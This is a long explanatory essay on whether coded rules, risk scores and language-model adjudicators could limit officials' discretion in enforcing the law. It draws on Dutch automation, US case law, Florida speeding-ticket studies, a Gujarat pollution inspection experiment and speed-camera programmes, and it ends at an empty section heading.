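# Using AI to limit officials' discretion in enforcing the law

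## What is enforcement discretion, and how could a machine limit it?

Enforcement discretion is an official's legal freedom to choose whether to enforce a rule, against whom, and how severely. A police officer uses it when letting a driver off with a warning, as does a prosecutor when dropping a charge or a benefits officer when deciding which claimant to investigate. Agencies could hardly work without it, because they never have the staff to pursue every breach. But it also allows an official to spare friends, treat a disliked group harshly or pursue a political opponent. One remedy is to publish fixed criteria for enforcement decisions and have a machine apply them, so that officials cannot alter them case by case. Governments have tried versions of this for decades in traffic fines, benefits administration and the courts.

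### One speeding offence, four choices

Suppose a driver does 65 kilometres an hour where the limit is 50. Whether the driver faces a penalty depends on four choices, and different people may make each of them.

A police force has too few patrol cars to cover every road, so it must choose where to send them. American law leaves that choice almost entirely to the police. Berman, in *A Government of Laws and Not of Machines* (2018), points out that they may use any criteria, or none, as long as they avoid those the Constitution forbids. Officers on patrol then decide whom to stop. Several cars may be speeding at once, and traffic law is so detailed that an officer who wants a reason to stop a particular car can usually find one. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites a federal case in which an officer testified to doing this.

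Officials next choose whether to penalise. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how this worked in the Netherlands until 1990. The officer warned drivers who seemed likely to heed a warning and ticketed the rest. Researchers have since measured racial differences in this kind of leniency among American officers. Finally, officials choose how large the penalty should be. If the Dutch driver did not pay, the file went to a public prosecutor, who usually asked for a larger sum but could lower it or drop the case in view of the circumstances. After that, the file went to a judge.

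In 1990 the Netherlands moved these offences from criminal to administrative law and built a computer system to handle them. A camera photographs the number plate, police staff enter the data, and a central collection agency's computer sends out the fine. The fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit is fixed, whatever the reason. A person with the power to judge the case sees it only if the driver appeals. Under the old system, a driver who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing might get a smaller fine, but the new law no longer allowed this. Officials on the road therefore lost three of the four choices, and only the first remains, because the police still decide where to put the cameras.

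### Selective enforcement and the American courts

Officials can choose among violators without abusing their power. Selective enforcement, in the sense that worries critics, means enforcing a rule against some violators and not others for reasons the rule does not recognise, such as race or politics. An officer who stops the fastest of several speeding cars is setting a priority, but one who picks out a speeding car because it has the opposition party's sticker is enforcing selectively. Both drivers were speeding, and both get the same ticket. Dickinson quotes an old warning by Robert Jackson, the Supreme Court justice, that a prosecutor "will pick people he thinks he should get" rather than cases that need prosecuting.

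Courts in the United States seldom intervene in enforcement decisions. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of drugs in lethal injections. The U.S. Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce, though Congress can override that presumption by writing enforcement guidelines into the statute. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the Court upheld the prosecution of a man who had written to officials that he would not register for military service. It held that anyone alleging selective prosecution must prove both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose. *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) added that defendants who want the government's files to support a claim of racial selection must first show that the government declined to prosecute similarly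 situated people of other races.

The justices had practical reasons. An agency weighs its resources, chances of success and other priorities, and judges are poorly placed to second-guess the result. Refusing to act usually coerces nobody, and inquiring into a prosecutor's motives delays the trial and may reveal enforcement policy. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the outcome in *Heckler* but called the presumption "fundamentally at odds with rule-of-law principles" and would have let courts review refusals while deferring to sensible ones. The Court has also been inconsistent. *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025) observes that the Court has described prosecutorial discretion as absolute but has also insisted that agencies may not simply disregard their statutory duties.

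In *Armstrong*, the defence produced a list of all 24 crack cocaine and related cases that a public defender's office had closed in 1991, and every defendant on it was Black. The Court found the list insufficient because it did not identify anyone of another race whom prosecutors could have charged but didn't. The majority thought defendants could find such people, for instance through state court cases. That seems optimistic, because people the government lets go leave few records that an outsider can search. A system that logged every detected violation, including those that drew no penalty, would supply the missing comparison, even if humans still made all the decisions.

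### Rules, standards and Davis's proposal

Lawyers distinguish rules, which specify in advance what the law requires, from standards, which leave that to be judged in each case. A speed limit is a rule, but an exception for drivers with a "reasonable excuse" is a standard. Rules are easier to predict and to apply evenly, but they also catch people nobody meant to punish, such as a driver rushing an injured child to hospital. Standards can take account of that driver's situation, but they also let the official's sympathies influence the decision.

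Precise rules remove only part of an official's discretion. The Dutch officer of the 1980s enforced a precise speed limit but was still free to let the driver go. Limiting that freedom requires a further rule about enforcement itself, such as one that officers must ticket every driver they record at ten kilometres an hour or more over the limit.

Kenneth Culp Davis, a law professor at the University of Chicago, made the best-known case for rules about enforcement in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). Davis wanted governments to abolish unnecessary discretionary power and to confine, structure and check the rest. Confining means setting outer limits, chiefly through rules. Structuring means controlling how officials choose inside those limits, chiefly by publishing policies and giving reasons for decisions. Checking means having someone else supervise and review the choice. A traffic force that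 followed Davis would write down its ticketing threshold, publish it, and have a supervisor compare officers' warnings with their tickets. Davis was especially wary of leniency because "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate". He also admired the American Social Security Administration, where computers already did most of the work on old-age and survivors' claims.

Davis wanted the best degree of restraint for each power in each set of circumstances, not the maximum. The sociologist Albert Reiss (1970), who reviewed the book for the *Michigan Law Review*, objected that Davis never explained how to find that degree. Reiss also complained that the book offered no before-and-after evidence that confining discretion reduces injustice. He suspected that rules create discretion of their own, since an official with more rules has more of them to choose from. Of Davis's three methods,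 Reiss guessed that openness protects people most and is the easiest to subvert. The complaint about evidence is easier to answer now, because agencies that automated have left records to compare. Reiss's first objection still stands, and it applies equally to anyone who proposes using a machine to limit discretion.

### From the counter to the designer's desk

Bovens and Zouridis base their account of automated government on the observation that when software takes a choice away from officials, somebody has usually made that choice in advance. They start from the "street-level bureaucrat", a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has substantial discretion over benefits or penalties. In a "screen-level" agency, such employees still handle cases, but they use electronic forms and decision trees that leave them little discretion. In a "system-level" agency, the computer handles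 routine cases from start to finish, and the most important staff are those who design the system.

The second Dutch case, the student grants office, went through all of these changes. Its officials once decided case by case. They gave women less than men on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for university unaided. The office began using computers in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new statute in 1986, the computer decided applications without them, and officials dealt with objections.

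The gain was real, since the program's decisions did not depend on who came by car. But the designers had to turn the statute into definitions and steps, not all of which the statute settled. An administrative court later rejected their translation of the provisions on travel expenses. A designer's reading applies to every file, rather than only those that one prejudiced clerk handles, which is one reason to ask whether automation concentrates control over an agency.

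*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) updates this account. By 2014, computers were deciding 77% of Dutch child benefit applications, and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year were also processed without an official. Software engineers appeared to have gained discretion since 2000, and data analysts, who work out which kinds of case count as risky, had also acquired a good deal. However, the paper also cites a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that front-line staff in automated agencies kept their room for interpretation and that the technology had merely hidden it. Where the law is complex, staff can still influence the outcome through how they enter the facts. The paper covers agencies that process cases in bulk, and does not claim that street policing or the courts have changed in the same way.

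### Three kinds of machine, three roles

"Machine" covers devices that work quite differently. A coded rule is a legal rule written as a program that gives the same output for the same inputs. A speeding rule, for example, could calculate the fine from the measured speed and the limit. A risk score is a number, usually estimated from past cases, that predicts an outcome such as reoffending or fraud. In traffic enforcement, it might predict crashes at a certain junction on wet Friday evenings. A language-model adjudicator is a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that reads a case file and applies criteria written in ordinary language.

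Bovens and Zouridis expected automation to be easiest for laws with an if/then structure and harder for laws that list interests for an official to weigh. Language models reduce this difficulty, because an agency can now ask a model to apply a standard such as "reasonable excuse" without first breaking it down into conditions.

Each kind of machine can replace the official, recommend a decision, or audit the official's decisions afterwards. If the machine only recommends, the official can still override it by deciding differently.

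| | Replace | Recommend | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded rule | Camera system issues the fixed fine | Handheld device shows the set fine; the officer decides | Program lists tickets that depart from the set fine |
| Risk score | Software posts patrols where it predicts most crashes | Software ranks the roads; a sergeant chooses | Analysts compare actual patrols with predicted crashes |
| Language-model adjudicator | Model grants or refuses a driver's appeal | Model drafts a decision for an official to sign | Model flags similar excuses that officials treated differently |

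People disagree about which machines suit which enforcement decisions. Berman would limit predictive models to decisions where the law already gives officials wide latitude, such as where to post patrols, because mistakes there do little harm to individuals. She would not use them for decisions that the law tightly constrains, such as arrests, because many models cannot explain their results and their errors fall arbitrarily. Her argument depends largely on the harm from patrols being small, but residents of a neighbourhood that gets extra patrols year after year may not find it small. Berman grants that over-policing damages the law's legitimacy, but she sees this as a reason to use prediction, since it might correct biased deployment.

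### What "transparent" and "fixed" require

A transparent enforcement system lets an outsider see the criteria actually in use and the facts the machine took in, and reproduce the result from them. A fixed system applies to everyone the criteria that were in force when the person acted. Nobody, from the data-entry clerk to the minister, may change the criteria for a single case, and any general change must be public and apply only to later conduct.

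A system's criteria can be fixed but secret, as when police set their cameras to ignore the first few kilometres an hour over the limit and don't disclose the margin. They can also be public but unstable, as when an agency posts its policy online and rewrites it every week. Even a system whose criteria are both fixed and public can select badly. In *Wayte*, the government had a policy of prosecuting only men who reported their own failure to register or were reported by others, and the Court accepted that officials had treated all reported men alike. Of an estimated 674,000 men who had not registered, the 13 under indictment when the case reached the appeals court were all vocal objectors.

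Publication helps outsiders predict a result to a degree that depends on what the agency publishes. If it publishes the rule, a driver who knows the speed and the limit can look up the fine before setting out. The prediction will be wrong only if the program departs from the published text, so the agency should release the code too.

A published formula is harder for a reader to apply. Suppose a score gives two points for each fine in the past three years and one for a licence less than two years old, and the agency sends drivers with five points or more to a prosecutor. A new driver with two fines in that period can work out that she has five points and will be referred, but only if she knows the weights, the exact definition of each input, the cut-off and what the agency's records contain. The cut-off is a policy choice, because a lower one catches more dangerous drivers but also more harmless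 ones. Many risk scores are far more complicated. Berman notes that one can explain a decision tree in plain language but usually not a neural network, so an outsider might have the complete formula and still need to run it to learn the result. Agencies also re-estimate scores as new cases come in, which changes the criteria each time.

An outsider learns least from a published prompt, the written instructions to a language model. The driver can read that the model should cancel a fine where there was a "reasonable excuse", and can guess that a medical emergency qualifies and being late for work does not. For anything in between, the answer depends on the model's training, which the prompt does not reveal, and the same file may get different answers on different runs. To predict the result, the driver would need access to the model, to submit an invented file many times with the same settings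 and count the results. An agency that wants its criteria to stay fixed also has to freeze the model along with the prompt, because a newer version could decide the same appeal the other way from the same prompt.

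## What does official discretion cost, and what does it protect?

Officials who choose whom to penalise can treat people unfairly, but they can also use knowledge that isn't in any rulebook. A machine with fixed criteria removes much of the unfairness and much of the knowledge, so the size of each matters. Some of the best evidence comes from speeding tickets in Florida, for the unfairness, and factory inspections in India, for the useful knowledge.

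### Same speed, different odds of a ticket

Police records alone cannot show whether officers stop drivers fairly, because the records include only drivers the officers chose to stop. *High-Frequency Location Data Show That Race Affects the Likelihood of Being Stopped* (List, Brandon and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of officers who stop minority drivers at any speed but white drivers only for the worst speeding. Anyone using those officers' records would be comparing ordinary minority drivers with reckless white drivers, and equal fines for the two groups would hide the discrimination.

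The ride-hailing company Lyft had data that could solve this problem, because its drivers' phones report their location while they work. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, uses the records of 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida. The researchers calculated speeds from the distance between location readings ten seconds apart, and added details of the road and the car. They obtained the state's speeding citations through a freedom of information request and matched them to drivers by licence number and time. Because the time an officer writes down may be slightly wrong, they looked for the last moment before the recorded time when the car slowed for a reason unrelated to a passenger. The final data had about 19.4 million readings, including many from drivers whom police did not stop.

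Minority Lyft drivers were 24% to 33% more likely to get a speeding ticket than white Lyft drivers going the same speed, and they paid 23% to 34% more in fines. The absolute gap is small, about one extra ticket in 28 years of full-time driving even by the largest estimate, mainly because Lyft drivers seldom speed by much.

The researchers attribute the gap to animus, meaning that some officers prefer to enforce the law against minority drivers. They infer this by ruling out statistical discrimination, in which officers who care only about safety treat two groups differently because one crashes or reoffends more often. They found no difference between white and minority drivers in either rate.

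That pattern does not quite establish animus, because an officer who bears minority drivers no ill will but wrongly believes they are more dangerous would produce it too. The evidence that the groups are equally safe is also limited, since the analysis covers only about 1,400 citations, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025). Whether officers are hostile or mistaken matters to a police force choosing a remedy, because training might correct a false belief but would probably do little about hostility. It matters less to the driver, who in either case gets a ticket for a reason unrelated to their speed.

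The study has other limits. The researchers had to infer drivers' race with a model that used profile photographs, names, home addresses and other data. They trained it on the 45.7% of drivers who were registered voters and had reported their own race. The model's mistakes probably make the measured gap smaller than the true one, because they put some drivers in the wrong group. Lyft drivers also have more reason than most people to avoid tickets, and the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, cautions that the results may not hold for other drivers or other states. The study compares drivers in the same places, so it does not measure any bias in where commanders send patrols.

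List and colleagues suggest that speed cameras could reduce selective enforcement. Their data cannot test this, but places that have installed cameras can.

### Nine miles an hour over the limit

Officers also decide how much a speeding driver pays. In Florida the fine jumps by about $75 when a driver is ten miles an hour over the limit, and a lenient officer can write down a lower speed. Goncalves and Mello (2021) studied how the Florida Highway Patrol used this power in *A Few Bad Apples?*. Over 30% of the drivers it stopped got a ticket for exactly nine miles an hour over, while less than 1% of tickets were for eight or ten. Drivers' real speeds would not cluster like that, so officers must have been writing "nine" for many people who were going faster.

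White drivers got this discount more often. According to Econofact's *What Drives Racial Differences in Speeding Tickets?* (2021), a research summary for general readers, 34% of white drivers' tickets were for nine miles an hour over the limit, compared with 25% of minority drivers' tickets. Differences in driving speed were too small to explain the gap. Lenient officers' tickets do not record the true speed, so the researchers looked at officers who almost never gave discounts. Among the drivers they ticketed, Black and Hispanic drivers were only about one mile an hour faster than white drivers.

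The researchers then measured each officer separately. About 42% of officers accounted for the whole disparity, and a third gave practically no discounts to anyone. Dismissing the 5% who discriminated most would barely have reduced the disparity. Reassigning officers would have reduced it much more, because the strictest ones worked disproportionately in counties with large minority populations. In a simulation that sent lenient officers to those counties, the disparity almost vanished.

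Looking for prejudiced officers can miss part of the problem. An officer who gives no discounts treats every driver alike, but minority drivers still pay more if many such officers are posted to minority areas. Changing the race or sex of the officers may not help much either. In Florida, discrimination was more common among white officers and among men. But *Speed Discounting and Racial Disparities*, a study of tickets in Boston, found that minority officers were harsher on all drivers, and especially on minority drivers. Fining every driver for the speed on the radar would end the disparity in discounts, whatever its cause, but everyone who now gets a discount would pay more, including a quarter of ticketed minority drivers.

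### Like cases and different officials

Discretion can be unfair even when nobody is prejudiced. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation in judgments "noise", as distinct from bias, which pushes judgments in one direction. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, by the philosopher Tasioulas, summarises the types they describe. The same judge may decide differently on different days, perhaps because a football team lost at the weekend. Some judges are harsher than others on average, and judges can disagree about which cases deserve harshness.

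Goncalves and Mello (2025), in *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, examined about 1.7 million Florida tickets written by 1,960 officers. Officers who patrolled the same county on the same shift differed considerably in how often they gave discounts. Their strictness was unrelated to how many tickets they wrote or to the driver characteristics that predict reoffending. So two similar drivers on the same road could pay different amounts depending on which officer stopped them.

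That accident also let the researchers compare, almost as in an experiment, drivers who met strict officers with drivers who met lenient ones. They found that an extra $125 on the fine reduced the chance of another traffic offence in the following year by 1.6 percentage points. They estimate that the reoffending rate would have been 2.2% lower if every officer had charged the full fine. The gain is modest, but it goes against the idea that officers' leniency makes the roads safer.

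Companies face inconsistent officials too. Kang and Silveira found that California's water pollution regulator charged sewage treatment plants very different penalties for violations that looked identical in the data. Some differences may have been reasonable, because an official who has dealt with a plant for years can know things the researchers could not see. The Florida comparison is less open to this objection, since it averages over hundreds of drivers for each officer. Judges' sentences also vary, which is one reason courts have tried guidelines and risk scores.

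### The polluters of Gujarat

Officials in the Indian state of Gujarat used their discretion more effectively. The state's pollution regulator had strong powers, including closing a plant or cutting off its utilities. But it had too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules prescribed, so it chose which ones to visit. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of increasing inspections while giving the regulator less choice over which plants to visit.

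J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes an experiment with 960 highly polluting plants, 481 of which were picked at random for extra inspections. Each of these 481 plants was due one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. The regulator could not steer the extra visits towards plants it suspected. The other 479 plants carried on as before.

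Inspections roughly doubled, but compliance improved only slightly, which the researchers attribute to the extra visits going to the wrong plants. Inspectors on random visits found fewer extreme polluters than they did when the regulator chose the target. Suppose 5 plants in 100 are extreme polluters and inspectors can make 20 visits. Random visits will find one extreme polluter on average. If the regulator can pick plants that are three times as likely to be extreme polluters, the visits will find three on average. Each visit takes the same time, but visiting a plant that is within the limits, or only just over them, does little to reduce pollution.

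The experiment changed both the number of inspections and the way plants were chosen. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a mathematical model of a regulator that has a rough idea of how much each plant pollutes and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. The model, estimated from the experiment, implies that half the plants normally get less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may get ten. It also implies that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This last figure comes from a simulation, so it depends on the model being roughly right, unlike the finding that random visits turned up fewer extreme violators.

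The experiment compared officials with a lottery, which ignores everything known about a plant, so it does not show that regulators need human discretion to find polluters. A risk score based on earlier pollution readings would be a much better method than a lottery. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator's information was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A score might therefore find polluters better than officials do, especially if the state installed better sensors. But some of what officials know may never reach a database, such as a neighbour's complaint or a manager who keeps inspectors waiting at the gate.

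The freedom to choose targets also gives officials leverage over factory owners, because an official can inspect one factory ten times a year and another not at all. J-PAL notes that rules exist partly to stop regulators from pursuing their own goals. Targeting can reduce pollution on average even if some officials abuse it.

The results from Gujarat and Florida are compatible because they concern different choices. In Gujarat, officials were choosing which plants to inspect, and their suspicions were useful. In Florida, officers had already found the speeding driver and measured the speed. Discretion over the fine let officers' sympathies influence the amount, and on average it made drivers a little more likely to reoffend.

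### The argument from mercy

Defenders of discretion care about more than efficiency. They worry about people like the driver rushing an injured child to hospital, and their argument runs as follows:

1. People who write rules cannot foresee every situation that the rules will cover.
2. A rule will therefore sometimes penalise someone when the penalty does nothing for the rule's purpose, or when it would be cruel.
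3. It is wrong to impose the full penalty in such a case.
4. Avoiding that wrong takes someone who can look at the case and has the power to depart from the rule.
5. So if a machine with fixed criteria replaces every official who has that power, it will commit wrongs that the officials could have avoided.

Smuha (2024), in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, argues that code can't replace discretion in cases nobody foresaw. Belgian law lets migrants apply for a residence permit from inside the country if "exceptional circumstances" justify it. Legislators left the phrase open so that officials could respond to unforeseen situations. A programmer who turned it into code would have to list the circumstances that count, or find data to stand in for them, and the list would contain only what the programmer had thought of or wanted to include. Adding more exceptions would help, but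 no list could cover every future case.

Officials can be just as rigid without a computer. Smuha also describes a case in which an authority refused someone protection from indiscriminate violence in an armed conflict, based solely on the ratio of casualties to population in the area. The EU's Court of Justice said that such a test could deny protection to people who needed it, and that the authority should have considered all the circumstances.

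Tasioulas distinguishes two values that people tend to confuse in this argument. Equity means adjusting a law to avoid injustice in a particular case, while mercy means leniency out of compassion. A driver who speeds up for a moment to let an ambulance through has a claim in equity, because the speed limit was never meant to stop that. A driver who sped because she was late for work, and whose husband died the following day, has no such claim. She did what the rule was meant to prevent, but an official might still cancel the fine out of pity.

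Equity is easier to write into a rule than mercy, because people can argue about what a law is for and add an exception when they agree. Mercy depends on the offender's whole life, which the rule may not mention. Tasioulas has defended a strong role for both in the courts, but he sets them aside in this chapter because he regards them as separate from the rule of law. By the rule of law he means qualities such as clear, public and consistently applied rules. On that view, a machine could fully satisfy the rule of law and still treat people without mercy.

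Some philosophers deny that leniency is owed to anyone. Kant called equity "a mute divinity that must not be heard" and considered mercy towards offenders a grave injustice, except in narrow cases. Tasioulas notes that Bentham and Hegel were broadly sceptical too. Few legislatures have gone as far as Kant, and statutes often contain phrases like "reasonable excuse" that call for judgement. For most people, the harder question is whether officials can be trusted with this discretion.

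The Florida evidence suggests that officers hand out leniency unequally. Minority drivers got fewer discounts on their fines, and every driver's chance of a discount depended on which officer was on duty. This supports Davis's warning about leniency. The inequality is also hard to remedy, because a driver who pays the full fine has paid only what the law allows.

A defender of mercy can fairly answer part of this by pointing out that the Florida discount was a routine favour. It went to nearly a third of ticketed drivers, and most of them are very unlikely to have been in desperate circumstances. Inequality in routine favours doesn't prove that officers would also be unfair to a driver with a dying passenger, though it gives little reason to trust that they would be fair. Withdrawing leniency from everybody is also a poor way to help the drivers who get too little of it.

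Goncalves and Mello's 2025 paper found that officers tended to charge the full fine to the drivers most likely to reoffend. With a discount, those drivers would have reoffended about 15% more often than the drivers who got one. This pattern is bad for safety, because the drivers officers gave discounts to are the ones who respond most to a full fine. For that group, the researchers estimate that each extra dollar in fines would prevent nearly two dollars of harm from crashes. Many people would think it fair to be harder on the worst drivers, and the researchers don't claim that officers are wrong to put fairness first.

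A police force that agreed with its officers' leniency could put it in writing, for example by halving the fine for anyone with no offence in the past three years. A machine could then give drivers with the same record the same discount, whatever their race. A clean record depends on past policing, so the rule would still preserve some of the old racial disparity. But it would cover most of what Florida officers now do informally.

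The rule would not help in a case that nobody foresaw, and there the argument from mercy is still strong. But an official who handles appeals and has time to hear the driver's story could show that mercy, without every patrol officer having the power to depart from the rule. The official would have to give written reasons, which would make unequal treatment easier to spot than it is at the roadside. However, people would have to know about the appeal and manage to use it.

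### If every offence led to a fine

Officials usually miss most offences, and legislators know this when they set penalties. A machine that caught every offence would change the effect of a penalty, even if the amount stayed the same.

The expected penalty for an offence is the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. If the fine is $200 and the police catch one offence in 100, a driver who speeds pays $2 each time on average. If a machine catches every offence, the same driver pays $200 each time. The table shows the effect on someone who speeds 100 times a year and doesn't change their behaviour.

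| Share of offences caught | Fine | Expected cost per offence | Expected cost of 100 offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $200 | $2 | $200 |
| 1 in 10 | $200 | $20 | $2,000 |
| All | $200 | $200 | $20,000 |
| All | $2 | $2 | $200 |

Most drivers would slow down long before they had paid $20,000, but full enforcement at the old fine still makes the law a hundred times as severe without changing its text.

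Imposing the same fine for every offence would also make the law more equal. If a white driver's expected cost is $2 per offence, the Lyft figures imply that a minority driver's is between $2.46 and $2.68. That difference would disappear because officials could no longer choose which violators to fine.

Other penalties depend on weak enforcement. In the Australian state of Queensland, a driver who goes 13 to 20 kilometres an hour over the limit gets three demerit points, and one who collects 12 points in three years can lose their licence. If the police catch one offence in 100, a driver who speeds like this once a week can expect fewer than five points in three years and will probably keep their licence. If a machine catches every offence, the same driver reaches 12 points in four weeks.

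Full enforcement also increases the number of hard cases. Suppose that drivers commit a million speeding offences a year and that one in 1,000 is a real emergency. At the old rate of detection, police catch about ten of those 1,000 emergency drivers and let some of them off. The rest avoid a fine because no one detects the offence. Under full enforcement, all 1,000 get a fine and each has to contest it.

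### Should penalties fall, and who would lower them?

The argument for cutting fines starts from the economist Gary Becker's theory of deterrence. As *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (Gauriot and Wisniewska, 2026) explains it, a penalty deters people when its expected cost exceeds what they expect to gain from the offence. If legislators thought that a $200 fine with a 1% chance of detection deterred enough people, a $2 fine that offenders are certain to receive should deter about as many.

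That fine would be right only if $2 was the right amount to begin with. Perhaps legislators wanted to deter more speeding but could not afford the police. If each offence does $10 of harm on average, a $10 fine for every offence would make drivers take that harm into account, and both $2 and $200 would be wrong. Legislators may also have chosen $200 because they thought a speeding driver deserved to pay it, whatever the odds of getting caught. On that view, the fine should not be cut just because more drivers are caught, since those who used to escape were lucky. This view is easier to hold about dangerous driving than about the many minor rules that people break without noticing.

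Drivers do not respond to penalties quite as Becker's theory predicts. Finnish speeding fines become income-based, and much larger, when a driver exceeds the limit by more than 20 kilometres an hour. Kaila (2026), in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, found that drivers do not cluster just below that threshold, although they would if they were weighing costs and benefits. Larger fines made people less likely to reoffend, but the effect soon wore off.

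Gauriot and Wisniewska found something similar in Queensland, which raised its speeding fines sharply in July 2022. They compared drivers caught by fixed cameras just before and just after the change. Where only the fine went up, they found no comparable fall in reoffending. For drivers 11 or 12 kilometres an hour over the limit, the state also raised the demerit points from one to three, and reoffending fell by 4.6 percentage points, or about 13%. Many drivers may not have known the penalties. In a survey a year later, two thirds could not identify the new lowest speeding bracket.

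Gauriot and Wisniewska also cite research by Dušek and Traxler, who found that getting a ticket has a large effect on later speeding and that the size of the fine adds little. Goncalves and Mello found that larger fines in Florida had a small effect. Their estimate implies that cutting a fine by 10% would raise reoffending by about 0.7%. Together these studies suggest that a government that catches nearly everyone could charge much less and still deter most speeding, but they don't show how much less. All of them except Kaila's study of the Finnish threshold measure how people behave after a penalty, and none covers fines of a few dollars under anything like full enforcement.

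Governments have little incentive to find out. Queensland raised its fines in 2022, a year in which its cameras detected 743,539 speeding offences. The fine for driving 11 or 12 kilometres an hour over the limit went from 183 to 431 Australian dollars. The government said it aimed to eliminate road deaths and serious injuries by 2050. Queensland also sets its fines as multiples of a unit that it raises every year, so they rise unless somebody intervenes.

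Money can influence enforcement too. *Fiscal Incentives in LE* (2020) studied traffic policing in Saskatchewan, Canada, where a rule cut the province's share of fine revenue by 75% in towns with more than 500 people. Towns just above that size had more accidents and injuries than towns just below it, which suggests that the police made less effort where the province earned less. Drivers in towns just below the threshold had fewer days to pay and were more likely to pay late, which put them at risk of extra fees and licence suspension. So a government that depends on fines may police the roads more thoroughly, but it will be reluctant to reduce the fines.

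A legislature should ideally decide how to set fines before the machine is running, while the government still collects the old revenue. The law that authorises the machine could require the fine to fall as the share of offences caught rises. Somebody would then have to estimate how many offences the machine misses, perhaps from location data like Lyft's. The agency that collects the fines should not make this estimate, because it could charge more if it gave a lower figure for the share it catches.

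## Do automated fines treat people more evenly?

A speed camera measures every car that passes, and the driver's race or manner has no effect on the reading. Drivers at the same camera therefore get more equal treatment than drivers who meet a police officer. But people still decide where the cameras go, and some neighbourhoods receive far more fines than others. Cameras can also malfunction. In England, one fault led to drivers being wrongly accused for years before the company responsible for the cameras understood what was happening.

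### From a passing car to a fine

Chicago has one of the largest camera programmes in the United States. Sutton and Tilahun (2022), in *Red-Light and Speed Cameras*, a study for the city, describe how it works. When a sensor detects a car that seems to be speeding or running a red light, the system records photographs and video. Employees of a private contractor decide whether these show a violation and send the apparent violations to the city's Department of Finance, which makes the final decision and posts a notice to the registered owner.

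Illinois law requires a person to review every event that triggers a camera. In 2019 the reviewers found an enforceable violation in 28% of speed camera events and 31% of red-light events. A city that skipped the review and fined everyone who triggered a camera would send out more than three times as many tickets. The rejected events weren't necessarily sensor errors, because a reviewer might also reject a real violation if the number plate is unreadable.

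Officials also choose in advance where to put cameras and how much speeding to tolerate. State law allows Chicago's speed cameras only within an eighth of a mile of a school or park, and in no more than a fifth of those zones. By 2019 the city had put cameras in 68 of nearly 1,500 zones. The legal fine for driving 6 to 10 miles an hour over the limit was $35, but until 2021 the city sent that ticket only to drivers who were 10 over. Officials can fine many more people by lowering the tolerance, without changing the speed limit.

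An automated fine goes to the vehicle's owner, who may not have been driving. *Man vs. machine* (Quintanar, 2017) reports that officials in Lafayette, Louisiana, estimated this happened in 5% to 10% of cases. Owners there could name the real driver, but more often they just paid, especially when a young person had borrowed a parent's car. Some mistakes go uncorrected because contesting a ticket takes more effort than paying it.

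An agency can publish criteria for some of these choices too. Police Scotland (2026) retires a camera site when it has met its safety objectives, when road changes have made it unnecessary, or when it isn't reducing collisions or speeds. A review in February 2026 identified 16 sites in the west of Scotland to retire. Officials still have to judge whether a site meets the criteria, but outsiders can ask to see the collision figures.

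### Camera tickets and police stops

Quintanar used cameras to test whether Lafayette's police officers treated drivers evenly. A camera can ticket every speeding driver who goes by, while an officer can ticket only some of them. The city's two speed-camera vans parked at places drawn at random from a list, so drivers could not predict where the vans would be, just as they could not predict where they would meet a patrol car. Quintanar left out the fixed cameras at traffic lights because drivers knew about them and slowed down. If officers ignored race and sex, the drivers they ticketed should have resembled the drivers the vans caught under similar conditions.

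The sample had 1,914 daytime tickets from October 2007 to February 2008, about half of them from officers. After adjusting for the area, the time, the speed limit and the driver's speed, Quintanar found that an officer's ticket was 13.5 percentage points more likely than a van's to have gone to a woman and 7.7 points more likely to have gone to a Black driver.

The result for women is stronger than the result for race, since it appeared on both main roads and neighbourhood streets. The racial gap was no longer statistically significant when Quintanar analysed the two kinds of street separately. The comparison between officers and vans is also imperfect, because officers worked more in neighbourhoods and near schools, while the vans tended to park on faster roads. Quintanar argues that the same people use both, as residents have to take the main roads to get home. That is plausible, but the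 drivers in the two settings may still have differed somewhat.

Later research in Chicago found a much larger racial difference. The researchers used mobile phone location data to estimate the racial make-up of drivers on particular roads, then compared it with that of the drivers police stopped there and the drivers who got speed camera tickets (UIC Today, *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*). On roads where half the drivers are Black, Black drivers get about 54% of the camera tickets but make up about 70% of police stops (University of Sydney, 2024). By these figures, a Black driver on such a road is about 1.2 times as likely as any other driver to get a camera ticket, and 2.3 times as likely to be stopped by police.

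Part of that difference may come from comparing unlike things, since police stop cars for many reasons besides speeding and don't always issue a ticket. Still, the gap is wide and fits the finding from Lyft's data that officers ticketed minority drivers more often than white drivers driving at the same speed.

Cameras make enforcement as a whole more even only if they replace police stops. American speed camera programmes grew by 40% between 2012 and 2022, but Streetsblog USA's *Is Automated Enforcement Making U.S. Cities Safer or Just Raising Revenue* (2024) cites a report that found little evidence that police had less contact with road users. According to the law review article *Speeding into the Future*, Washington, D.C., issued over 580,000 speed camera tickets in 2013, compared with roughly 80,000 from officers. A city can issue this many camera tickets while its officers still choose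 whom to stop. Biased tickets from officers then become a smaller share of all tickets, but the drivers who get them are no better off.

### The same camera, but not the same exposure

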